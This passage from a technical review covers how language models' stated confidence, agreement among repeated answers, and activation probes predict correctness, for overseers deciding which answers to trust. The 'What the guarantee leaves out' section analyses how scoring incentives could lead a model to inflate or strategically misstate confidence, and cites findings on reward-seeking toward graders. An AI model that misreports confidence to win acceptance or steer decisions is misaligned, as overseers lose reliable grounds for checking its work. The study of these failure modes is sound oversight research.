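A model can learn only from the confidence values it tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled three open models on mathematics problems before any confidence training. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and in most responses they used the same few high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

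They show why this habit persists. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model states the number i, uᵢ the average reward for stating it, and ū the average reward over all the numbers. The pressure to state i more often is

πᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

Suppose p is 0.6, and the model states 95% in 99 attempts out of 100 and 60% in the other. The average Brier rewards are −0.3625 for 95% and −0.24 for 60%, so the pressure toward 60% is about 0.0012. If the model stated both numbers equally often, the pressure would be about 0.031, roughly 25 times as large. Stating 60% gets little reinforcement because the model rarely does it.

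When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise. The model had mostly shifted between a few confidence values it used often. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. ConfTuner scores every number at once, but its loss is also an average over the model's current probabilities, so the same formula applies. This may partly explain why Qwen2.5 improved so little, though nobody has tested it.

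Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses per question and give each a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). With a success rate of 0.6, right responses get 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so the average is still 0.6. They then draw equally many examples for each target value so that training covers the whole range. The model learns to state low confidence after wrong answers, but it learns reasoning only from responses with right answers.

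This preparation lowered the ECE of models trained with Damani and colleagues' reward from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. AUROC rose on both, and accuracy didn't fall. The preparation also improved four other reinforcement learning methods, so poor exploration was probably limiting all five.

### Training without an answer key

All of these methods require known correct answers. Where the correct answers are unknown, a developer could score the stated confidence against agreement among the model's own answers. A proper scoring rule will then train the model to state the probability of agreement. If the correct total in the counting problem is 198, this training teaches the model to state 60% confidence in the wrong answer, 204, and 25% in the right one.

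Replacing correctness with agreement in the combined reward is worse still. An honest report then earns a², where a is the chance that the answer matches the others, so a model that answers "0" to every problem and states 100% confidence gets the full reward. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that reason by generating video. Rewarding agreement directly can make them settle on consistent but wrong outputs, such as marking no object when asked to outline one. Its method therefore computes the consensus before training and keeps it fixed. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly trains a language model on solutions that reach its own majority answer, since answers with more support are more often right. A fixed consensus stops the model from learning to answer "0" to everything,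 but it preserves any error that most attempts share.

Training a model's reports to agree with its behavior raises a related problem, because the model can also reach agreement by changing its behavior. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model's statements about itself and its actual behavior to match each other, and some versions hold one of the two fixed. For stated confidence, the answers would have to be held fixed. Otherwise, a model that habitually states 95% confidence could make that figure match its behavior by giving the same answer more often.

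Two studies use an answer key, although they present their method as learning from self-consistency. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) sets each confidence target to the share of ten attempts that match the correct answer. After a 3-billion-parameter Llama was trained on grade-school problems, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.207 to 0.057 on those problems and from 0.473 to 0.178 on the harder MATH-500.

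Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, preregistered a similar experiment on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and it failed. The experiment kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was right. AUROC on held-out trivia fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points. The filter had removed almost every question with a low target, so the model could fit the remaining data by stating 95% every time.

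Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 for a control with shuffled targets. But the model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers at 5% and 77.1% of those at 95%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18, and it still lost 7.5 points of accuracy. The result supports Wang, Luo and colleagues' view that a model must see examples of low confidence to express it. It provides little evidence about learning without labels, because Cacioli's targets also count matches with the correct answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets a target of 5%, although its answers agree completely.

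### What the guarantee leaves out

A scoring rule rewards a model for stating the probability of whatever outcome the grader records. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has a 68% chance of passing, and the model scores best on average by stating 68%. Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted a trivia answer as right if its word overlap with the reference answer exceeded a threshold, so strictly speaking, their model learned to predict whether the overlap would exceed that threshold. A developer has no outcome to score for work that nobody can grade, such as advice whose effects appear years later.

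Training also optimizes the reward only on the questions in the training set. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 on mathematics but 0.25 on other subjects. Finlay and colleagues' models answered only about 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and their ECE on that benchmark was 0.296 for the smaller model and 0.399 for the larger one.

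A scoring rule can also fail if the model gains something when the overseer accepts its answer. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of 0.05 for every accepted answer, perhaps because training also rewards completed tasks, and the overseer accepts answers with a stated confidence of at least 95%. Under the Brier rule, stating 95% when the model's actual confidence is p lowers its expected reward by (0.95 − p)². This is less than the bonus when p is between about 0.73 and 0.95, so the model states 95% for all those answers. When p is 0.8, the overseer loses an average of 0.8 units by accepting, although a check would have gained 2.2.

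The score itself can also give a model a stake in the decision. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) studies a decision-maker who asks an expert how likely each option is to succeed, takes the one with the highest number and sees only how that option turns out. Suppose a model proposes two repairs for a program, one with a 60% chance of working and one with a 10% chance. If it reports both chances honestly, the overseer tries the better repair and the model's expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If it states 0% for the better repair, the overseer tries the worse one and the expected penalty falls to 0.09, because its outcome is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule removes this problem when the decision-maker always takes the highest number, and they constructed an asymmetric rule that does. Scoring the model on correctness minus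 the Brier penalty also removes it in this example, since the better repair then earns an expected 0.36 and the worse one 0.01.

Stated confidence can change the outcome it predicts. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a prediction a fixed point if it is still accurate after the expert announces it. Suppose an overseer gives more computing time to projects with higher stated confidence, so that a project succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.6c, where c is the stated confidence. The fixed point is 50%, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. Stating 100% raises the chance of success to 80% and stating 0% lowers it to 20%, but both reduce the expected penalty to 0.20. The rule therefore rewards either extreme, although neither is accurate. The paper shows that, for yes-or-no outcomes, suitable rules can bring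 the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to a fixed point if the report's influence is limited, but that this is impossible in general with three or more outcomes. When grading answers, an overseer can avoid the problem by scoring each answer as it stood before anyone acted on the confidence.

The theory assumes that the reporter wants a high score and nothing else. A trained model may not seek a high score, or may have other goals as well, and one that does seek a high score poses a separate risk. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted something different from its users or developers. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

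If that tendency extends to stated confidence, more training could make a model better at predicting what its grader will accept. Its stated confidence would be honest on questions with a reliable answer key. But on a long report with an error that the grader would overlook, the model might state 95% confidence even if its activations contained evidence of the error, because training had never rewarded it for using that evidence.

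## What agreement among repeated answers measures

An overseer who can't retrain a model and sees only its answers can still measure sampling consistency by asking the same question several times and checking how often the answers agree. How well that agreement predicts correctness depends on the task, the model and how much the model reasons.

### An estimate of the model's overall probability

Let a₁ to aₙ be the final answers of n independent attempts, and let â be the most common one. Sampling consistency is

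SC = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = â]

where 1[aᵢ = â] is 1 if attempt i gave the answer â and 0 otherwise. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, derive a measure of this kind as an estimate of the probability of the model's most likely answer, taken over all the responses it might give. For a reasoning model, that probability is the sum over traces. In the counting problem, where 60% of traces end in 204, the estimate has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/n), which is 0.35 with two attempts, 0.22 with five and 0.17 with eight.

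More attempts reduce only part of the error. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) splits the expected squared distance between the estimate and the outcome y, again 1 or 0. For an answer with overall probability p, it is

p(1 − p)/n + (p − y)²

The first term is sampling error. The second is the model's own error, which stays the same however often the model runs. For 204, with p at 0.6, the formula gives these values:

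| Attempts | Sampling error | Total if 204 is right | Total if 204 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.280 | 0.480 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.208 | 0.408 |
| 8 | 0.030 | 0.190 | 0.390 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.160 | 0.360 |

The formula assumes that the overseer picked the answer before counting. Picking the most common answer afterward biases the estimate upward. With two attempts, for example, that answer's share can only be 0.5 or 1. Two attempts at the counting problem agree with probability 0.43 (0.6² + 0.25² + 3 × 0.05²), so the average share is 0.72, although the model reaches 204 only 60% of the time. Ni and colleagues avoid this bias by first generating one answer, taking the most likely token at each step, and then counting how many of 20 sampled responses match it.

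### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

For answers in sentences, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023, the measure that Podolak and Verma compared with stated confidence. To group the sampled responses by meaning, a second model judges whether one response follows from another, and two responses belong together if each follows from the other. If P(vₖ) is the share of responses in group k, the entropy, as Nan, He and colleagues (2025) write it in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, is

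U(q) = −Σₖ P(vₖ) log P(vₖ)

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, each time in different words. Six responses name Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. The ten distinct strings have an entropy of 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten responses, but grouping them by city lowers it to 1.3 bits. If the wrong responses had named four different cities, sampling consistency would still be 60%, but the grouped entropy would be 1.8 bits. Entropy therefore also reflects how the minority answers split, which may not matter to an overseer who only has to decide whether to accept "Canberra". Ni and colleagues prefer sampling consistency because it requires comparing each response with one answer instead of sorting all of them into groups.

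Small samples also make entropy look too low. Two attempts at the counting problem give an entropy of either 0 or 1 bit. The average is 0.57 bits, while the model's actual entropy is about 1.6 bits.

### Two attempts and a stated number

In older models, agreement was the better signal. On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, Nan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.891 for agreement and 0.636 for stated confidence in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In GPT-4o, the figures were 0.824 and 0.663. Stated confidence does much better relative to agreement in reasoning models.

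Del and colleagues compared the two signals in gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their 17 tasks cover mathematics, other STEM subjects, and a humanities group that includes law, business and psychology. They generated ten attempts per question and repeatedly drew two, five or eight of them. To average stated confidence over several attempts, they used only the attempts that gave the most common answer. They also tested a hybrid:

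hybrid = ½ × sampling consistency + ½ × average stated confidence

The table shows the AUROC of each signal, averaged over models and tasks.

| Signal | Attempts | Mathematics | Other STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
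| Hybrid | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Hybrid | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

On the 0–100 scale that Del and colleagues use, one stated number scored 71.3 in mathematics, the average of eight scored 81.4, and the hybrid scored 84.2 with only two attempts. The two-attempt hybrid also beat the average of eight numbers in the other two groups. Going from two attempts to eight raised the hybrid's score by about 4 points in mathematics and 2 in the other two groups, and took four times the compute.

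Agreement between two attempts is a weak signal because it has only two values. If h is the chance that the attempts agree when the chosen answer is right, and f is the chance when it is wrong, then

AUROC = ½ + ½(h − f)

Even with h at 0.9 and f at 0.5, this is only 0.70, because many right and wrong answers tie. Stated confidence breaks the ties. In the hybrid, an answer's score drops by 0.25 when the two attempts disagree, and its stated confidence would have to be higher by half the scale to make up for that. The hybrid therefore mostly ranks answers by agreement first, then by stated confidence among answers with the same agreement. This probably explains why Del and colleagues found that almost any weighting worked about equally well, as long as both signals had some weight.

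The large gain in mathematics depends heavily on AIME, which has only 60 problems but counts as much in the average as each of the other two sets, both with more than 1,300 questions. Moving from one stated number to the two-attempt hybrid raised AUROC from 0.664 to 0.895 on AIME, from 0.787 to 0.855 on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions and from 0.687 to 0.777 on GSM8K. On the two larger sets, the hybrid did about as well as the average of eight stated numbers (0.849 and 0.775), with two attempts instead of eight.

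### Tasks where agreement beats stated confidence

Del and colleagues conclude that agreement does not overtake stated confidence with up to eight attempts, which is true on average across tasks. On law questions, however, eight attempts gave an AUROC of 0.668 for agreement and 0.594 for stated confidence. Agreement between two attempts reached 0.614, already higher than stated confidence with eight. The law result comes from 1,101 questions and held in all three models, but nobody has explained it.

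On AIME, agreement had a higher AUROC than stated confidence with eight attempts (0.900 against 0.817), but this result is fragile. After a vote among eight attempts, gpt-oss-20b was right on about 98% of the 60 problems, so its AUROC depends on roughly one wrong answer. In the distilled DeepSeek model, stated confidence did better than agreement (0.952 against 0.897). The prompt also put stated confidence at a disadvantage by asking the models to reflect on how certain they were. Del and colleagues found that a simpler request substantially improved the results on AIME.

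With eight attempts, agreement also scored slightly higher in physics (0.794 against 0.786) and engineering (0.835 against 0.830). Those differences are too small to guide a choice of signal.

### Whether reasoning makes agreement more informative

Agreement performs better in the image-question experiments in *The Cost of Reasoning*. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio of sampling consistency for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, with ten attempts per question. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.

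| Dataset | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| OK-VQA | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

Welch and colleagues found the same pattern when they prompted three other models to reason. For all four models, the ratio rose on each of the first three datasets and fell on pet breeds. Calibration improved in every test, including those on pet breeds, where prompting the ordinary Qwen model to reason reduced its expected calibration error from 0.143 to 0.103. On pet breeds, then, agreement came closer to the success rate on average but became a worse guide to which answers were wrong. One possible reason is that the model recognizes a breed at once, so a trace might add variation that depends on which feature it mentions first rather than on how clearly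 the picture shows the breed.

Part of the gain on the other datasets comes from agreement's low starting point. When a model answers immediately, ten samples give only a coarse estimate of the answer-token probability, which the overseer could read exactly. On MMMU-Pro without reasoning, that probability had a ratio of 0.450, compared with 0.107 for agreement. On MathVista, though, agreement had a ratio of 0.767 with the reasoning model, well above the 0.432 for the ordinary model's answer-token probability.

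In two experiments on text, however, agreement was generally a weaker signal when reasoning was turned on or set to higher effort. Del and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort with equal token budgets. Agreement was markedly weaker at high effort in mathematics, physics and psychology, while stated confidence stayed strong. Althoubi switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged, and drew eight attempts per problem. With reasoning on, the AUROC of agreement on MATH-500 fell from 0.952 to 0.918 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.956 to 0.939 in the 32-billion-parameter one. The average over four other benchmarks fell by about 0.06 in both models, but agreement was better with reasoning off on only three of the five benchmarks.

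| | Welch and colleagues | Del and colleagues | Althoubi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | four open image-and-text models | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 8B and 32B |
| Comparison | immediate answers against reasoning | low against high effort | reasoning mode off against on |
| Attempts | 10 | equal token budgets | 8 |
| Measure | prediction rejection ratio | AUROC | AUROC |
| Agreement with more reasoning | better on three datasets, worse on one | worse | slightly worse |

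The different measures don't account for the conflict. Welch and colleagues also report the chance that an overseer accepts a wrong answer, averaged over all thresholds. If s is the model's accuracy and ties count as half, this chance equals

s(1 − s)(1 − AUROC) + ½(1 − s)²

For agreement on MathVista, it fell from 0.148 in the ordinary model to 0.038 in the reasoning model, which by the formula corresponds to a rise in AUROC from about 0.64 to 0.88. On the pets, AUROC fell from about 0.64 to 0.58.

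Token budgets may explain part of Del and colleagues' result, because short traces leave room for more attempts within the same budget. They can't explain Althoubi's, where both modes had eight attempts. A better candidate is how much the baseline models already reasoned. Welch and colleagues' ordinary models answered in a few tokens, while a text model at low effort, or with its reasoning mode off, can still write out some working. Agreement might become more informative with a little reasoning and less informative with a lot. But on MathVista, the reasoning model's traces were about eight times as long as the prompted model's, and agreement was still more informative. It is unknown whether images, the kind of training or the remaining errors account for the difference. Testing one model at several trace lengths, with the same number of attempts at each, would help to separate these explanations.

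### When a model repeats its mistake

Agreement can't reveal an error that every attempt shares. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. According to Althoubi's summary of the results, semantic entropy detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.46, compared with 0.88 for other errors. A score below 0.5 follows almost directly from the definition, because these errors have the lowest possible entropy. They tie with right answers that are also unanimous and look more certain than all other right answers. Self-consistent errors did not become rarer in larger models.

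*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often models can agree strongly on wrong answers. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, which don't have a separate reasoning stage. On the four-option science questions of GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. With the earlier payoffs, an overseer would on average lose 7.5 units by accepting these answers and gain 1.1 by checking them.

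*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) notes that earlier work had not measured what fraction of all errors would pass a consistency test. Ding's figures allow a rough estimate for GPT-4.1. High-agreement errors made up 37% of all cases (0.77 × 0.48), and the majority was wrong in 52%, so about 71% of the model's errors would have passed an 80% agreement threshold. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, the figure is about 39%.

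The errors were often stable across participants, who wrote their own prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who tested it. Asking a different company's model doesn't fully solve the problem, because two of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than they would by chance.

Reasoning models repeat mistakes too. Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, drew five answers per question and called a question reliable only if all five were right. Five right answers to a mathematics problem agree, so with perfect matching, disagreement can appear only on unreliable questions. If u is the share of unreliable questions with five identical wrong answers, the AUROC of answer entropy is

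AUROC = 1 − u/2

On MATH-500, the AUROC was 0.759 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.694 for gpt-oss-20b. The models may therefore have given the same wrong answer all five times on up to 48% and 61% of their unreliable questions, respectively. The true shares may be lower, because failing to match equivalent answers also lowers AUROC. On a synthetic arithmetic test, the upper limits were only 20% and 8%.

Chaudhury and colleagues also had each model compare its own solutions in pairs, and measured how much the ranking changed between rounds. A model may rank its solutions erratically even when they all reach the same wrong answer. Adding this instability to answer entropy required many extra model calls and raised AUROC on MATH-500 modestly, from 0.759 to 0.784 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.694 to 0.718 for gpt-oss-20b.

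In multiple-choice tests, some agreement comes from the format. Ding repeated part of the GPQA test with the options shuffled, and the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29. A model that favors option B will repeat that answer as long as the options stay in the same order. An overseer can detect this bias by shuffling the options between attempts and matching answers by content instead of letter.

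Lucky guesses set a further limit, because nothing in a model's output distinguishes them from unlucky ones. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the chance of guessing right. If the model either knows the answer or guesses at random, it knows K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers, and Althoubi shows that the highest possible AUROC is

K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

Gemma 3 12B answered 38.6% of GPQA questions correctly, so about 53% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses and the highest AUROC agreement could reach is 0.735. Its actual AUROC of 0.605 looks less poor against that ceiling than against a perfect score of 1.

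### When the range of answers narrows

Whether wrong attempts agree depends on how many different mistakes the model makes. Althoubi measures this with a collision index, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong attempts at a problem give the same answer. If nₐ of n wrong attempts give the answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If eight attempts are all wrong, with five giving 198 and the other three each giving a different total, the index is 20/56, or 0.36. Turning on reasoning mode raised the average index on MATH-500 from 0.379 to 0.509 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.297 to 0.487 for Qwen3 32B. The index rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. In nine of them, there were enough problems on which both modes made at least two errors to compare the modes on those problems alone. The index rose in all nine, so the increase doesn't come merely from the two modes failing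 on different problems.

Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. An overseer therefore sees fewer wrong answers from the reasoning mode, but those that remain are more likely to come with high agreement. (The number of distinct answers on MATH-500 also fell, from 522 to 339 in the smaller model, but some of that drop simply reflects the smaller number of errors.)

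Training can also narrow the range. Suppose a model solves a kind of counting problem by one method half the time and by another the rest of the time. If the methods give different totals, two attempts agree 50% of the time. Reinforcement learning then favors the first method, because it is right more often, until the model uses it in 95% of attempts. Two attempts now agree about 90% of the time, including on problems where the first method fails and the second would have worked.

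The direct evidence for this effect is limited. Althoubi cites Saha and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning with checkable answers reduced the variety of continuations at points where a model's reasoning could branch. They studied only traces that ended in correct answers, so this doesn't show that wrong answers became more alike. Among Althoubi's eight configurations, all four reasoning ones had a collision index above 0.45 on MATH-500, and all four non-reasoning ones were below it. But two configurations in each group are the same Qwen3 models with reasoning mode switched on or off, so at least part of this difference comes from the mode rather than from training.

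When most attempts share an error, voting makes the result worse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that, among small models tested on GPQA Diamond, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of problems for one model and 65.7% for another. Three signals meant to identify those problems in advance all failed. The paper's first version concluded that confidence does not track correctness, but a later version withdraws this claim for comparisons across questions. So even though agreement fails to flag these problems, it doesn't follow that every confidence signal fails on them.

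### Questions with several right answers

Disagreement can also make good answers look doubtful. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 responses, 6 name acetaminophen, 12 name ibuprofen and 2 are wrong. Although 90% of the responses are right, acetaminophen gets a consistency of only 0.3 and ibuprofen 0.6.

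The paper introduces 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six right answers. The table shows averages for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model.

| Right answers per question | Accuracy | Sampling consistency | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 94.7% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | 92.3% |

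Consistency fell as the questions got easier. In this model, it was 15.4 percentage points lower on questions with six right answers than on questions with one. The drop was only 5.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter version, probably because the larger model can produce more of the right answers and alternates among them. The AUROC of consistency was 0.753 when all four question types were mixed, compared with 0.802 for single-answer questions alone.

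Wang, Ni and colleagues propose adding up the token probabilities of all the sampled answers, so that several likely answers together raise the score. This raised AUROC on the mixed questions only slightly, from 0.753 to 0.767. The method would probably work less well in a reasoning model, because its answer-token probabilities are nearly all close to 1.

An unclear question has a similar effect. Nan and colleagues asked a model who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, when Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden in July. The model's responses were split between the two men because both held office that year. The researchers had a second language model read ten such responses and judge whether the disagreement came from the question or from missing knowledge. When they clarified the questions, disagreement fell sharply for those the second model had called ambiguous and hardly changed for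 those where it had found missing knowledge. An overseer who sees low agreement should therefore look at the answers before rejecting them, since rewording the question may be enough to resolve the disagreement.

### Outputs that an overseer can't match

A measure of agreement is only as accurate as the procedure that decides whether two answers are the same. That procedure can fail even on multiple-choice tests. One of Althoubi's models appeared to give 20 different answers on a test with four options, because the software counted responses that it couldn't map to an option as separate answers. After Althoubi removed those responses, four answers remained. The unmapped responses had made the model's answers look more varied than they were. They would also have distorted comparisons between models, because some models produced a larger share of them than others.

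Agreement is harder to measure for programs, proofs and long reports. Two programs can behave identically but share few lines, and two proofs can be valid but use different arguments. Comparing whole reports exaggerates disagreement. Suppose a report makes 20 independent claims, and the model would make each one in 97% of attempts. Only about 54% of attempts would then contain all 20 claims (0.97²⁰). An overseer would have to compare reports claim by claim, and compare programs by running them on the same tests. Testing measures agreement only on the inputs the overseer chose.

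## What probes can read from internal activations

A probe needs only one attempt at a question, whereas measuring agreement takes several. Because a probe reads the model's internal activations, it could in principle flag a wrong answer that the model gives every time. How useful its score is depends on what its builders trained it to predict and on what else correlated with that in their data.

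### Building a probe

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on six open reasoning models, using three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and a set of logic puzzles called KnowLogic. They followed these steps for each model and dataset:

1. Collect traces for up to 1,000 training questions.
2. Cut each trace into pieces. A trace often reaches several answers before the final one, so they started a new piece wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively", and merged pieces without an answer into a neighboring piece.
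3. Label the pieces. A second language model extracted the intermediate answer from each piece and compared it with the answer key.
4. Record the activations of the model's last layer at the last token of each piece.
5. Fit a small classifier that predicts the label from these activations.
6. Test the classifier on new questions.

The simplest classifier is linear. If e is the list of activations, it computes

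p = σ(w · e + b)

where w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues also tried classifiers with an extra layer of 16 or 32 units. From the ten most accurate candidates in each case they kept the smallest, which was linear in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

The last step matters because traces for the same question resemble each other, so a probe trained on some and tested on others can do well by recognizing the question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that this mistake inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model.

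### Accuracy and transfer

Zhang and colleagues report that every probe had an AUROC above 0.7 and an ECE below 0.1 on new questions from the dataset used to train it. Their tables contain a few exceptions, including an AUROC of 0.67 on the logic puzzles and three ECE values of 0.13 or 0.14. The best result, an AUROC above 0.9 on AIME for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is based on only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems.

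The next table shows how probes performed when moved between datasets, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |

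Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH. On AIME, the probe trained on logic puzzles ranked answers as well as one trained on AIME (0.81 against 0.80), but its ECE was 0.31 instead of 0.10. The likely cause is that a probe trained where right answers are common tends to score too high where they are rare. In this model's training data, 77% of the intermediate answers to MATH problems and 44% of those to logic puzzles were right. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that only about 12% were right in the AIME test.

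An overseer with some marked AIME answers could correct the scale, as with the compressed signal in the opening example. Correcting the scale can't help the GSM8K probe on logic puzzles, where its AUROC of 0.56 means it is only slightly better than chance at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

Transfer also varied between models. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a probe trained on logic puzzles had an AUROC of 0.89 on MATH. In QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of only 0.55 on GSM8K, although both datasets contain mathematics problems.

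Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop reasoning early. On MATH, stopping the distilled Llama model at the first intermediate answer that the probe scored above 0.9 kept its full accuracy of 88.6% and reduced the tokens it wrote by 19%. They conclude that the model contains information about correctness that it doesn't fully use. The title's claim that models "know" goes beyond the experiment, which shows only that an outside classifier can find this information.

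Another test was whether a probe could predict if the next intermediate answer would be right before the model had written it. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning, 69% halfway and 79% at its peak. About 70% of the answers in the test were right, so always predicting "right" would have beaten the probe until late in the piece. AUROC also rose toward the end, but a probe can rank answers fairly well by detecting which questions are hard, even if it detects nothing about the current attempt.

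### Answer, correctness and difficulty

Suppose the correct total in the counting problem is 198, and a trace will end with the answer 204. Three probes could give useful predictions about this trace, but only one of them would predict whether its answer is right.

| What the probe predicts | Label in training | Ideal output for this trace |
|---|---|---|
| Coming answer | the answer the trace ended in | 204 |
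| Correctness | whether that answer matches the key | wrong |
| Difficulty | share of attempts at the question that were right | 25% |

Builders can end up with a difficulty probe when they wanted a correctness probe. Take a test in which half the questions are easy, with 90% of attempts right, and half are hard, with 50% right. A probe that recognizes only the kind of question gives all attempts at easy questions one score and all attempts at hard ones a lower score. Of the right answers, 64% come from easy questions, and of the wrong ones, 83% come from hard questions. Its AUROC is therefore

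0.64 × 0.83 + ½ × (0.64 × 0.17 + 0.36 × 0.83) ≈ 0.74

This looks like a respectable correctness probe. Between two attempts at the same question, however, it can only guess.

A difficulty probe can still help an overseer decide which questions to check. It can't help choose between two answers to the same question, and it misses careless errors on easy questions. Builders can find out which kind of probe they have by adding measures of difficulty to the baseline or by comparing the probe's scores on right and wrong answers to the same question.

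### Reading the coming answer

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and on GPT-OSS-120B to predict which letter the model would finally choose on a multiple-choice question. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU with known errors marked, and GPQA Diamond, a harder set of science questions.

Linear probes that read a single token did little better than chance, because no one token reliably carries the answer at every point of a long trace. The researchers therefore used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far:

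z = Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ

Here hⱼ is the list of activations at token j, and the weights αⱼ add up to 1. A classifier then turns z into a probability for each of the four letters.

They compared the probe with two other ways of predicting the final letter from part of a trace. One cut the trace short and forced the model to answer. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the partial trace and named a letter only if the text had already indicated one.

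On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final letter with high accuracy from the start of the trace, long before Gemini could predict it from the text. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured this contrast by averaging the difference between the slopes of the probe's and Gemini's accuracy curves. For DeepSeek-R1, the average was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

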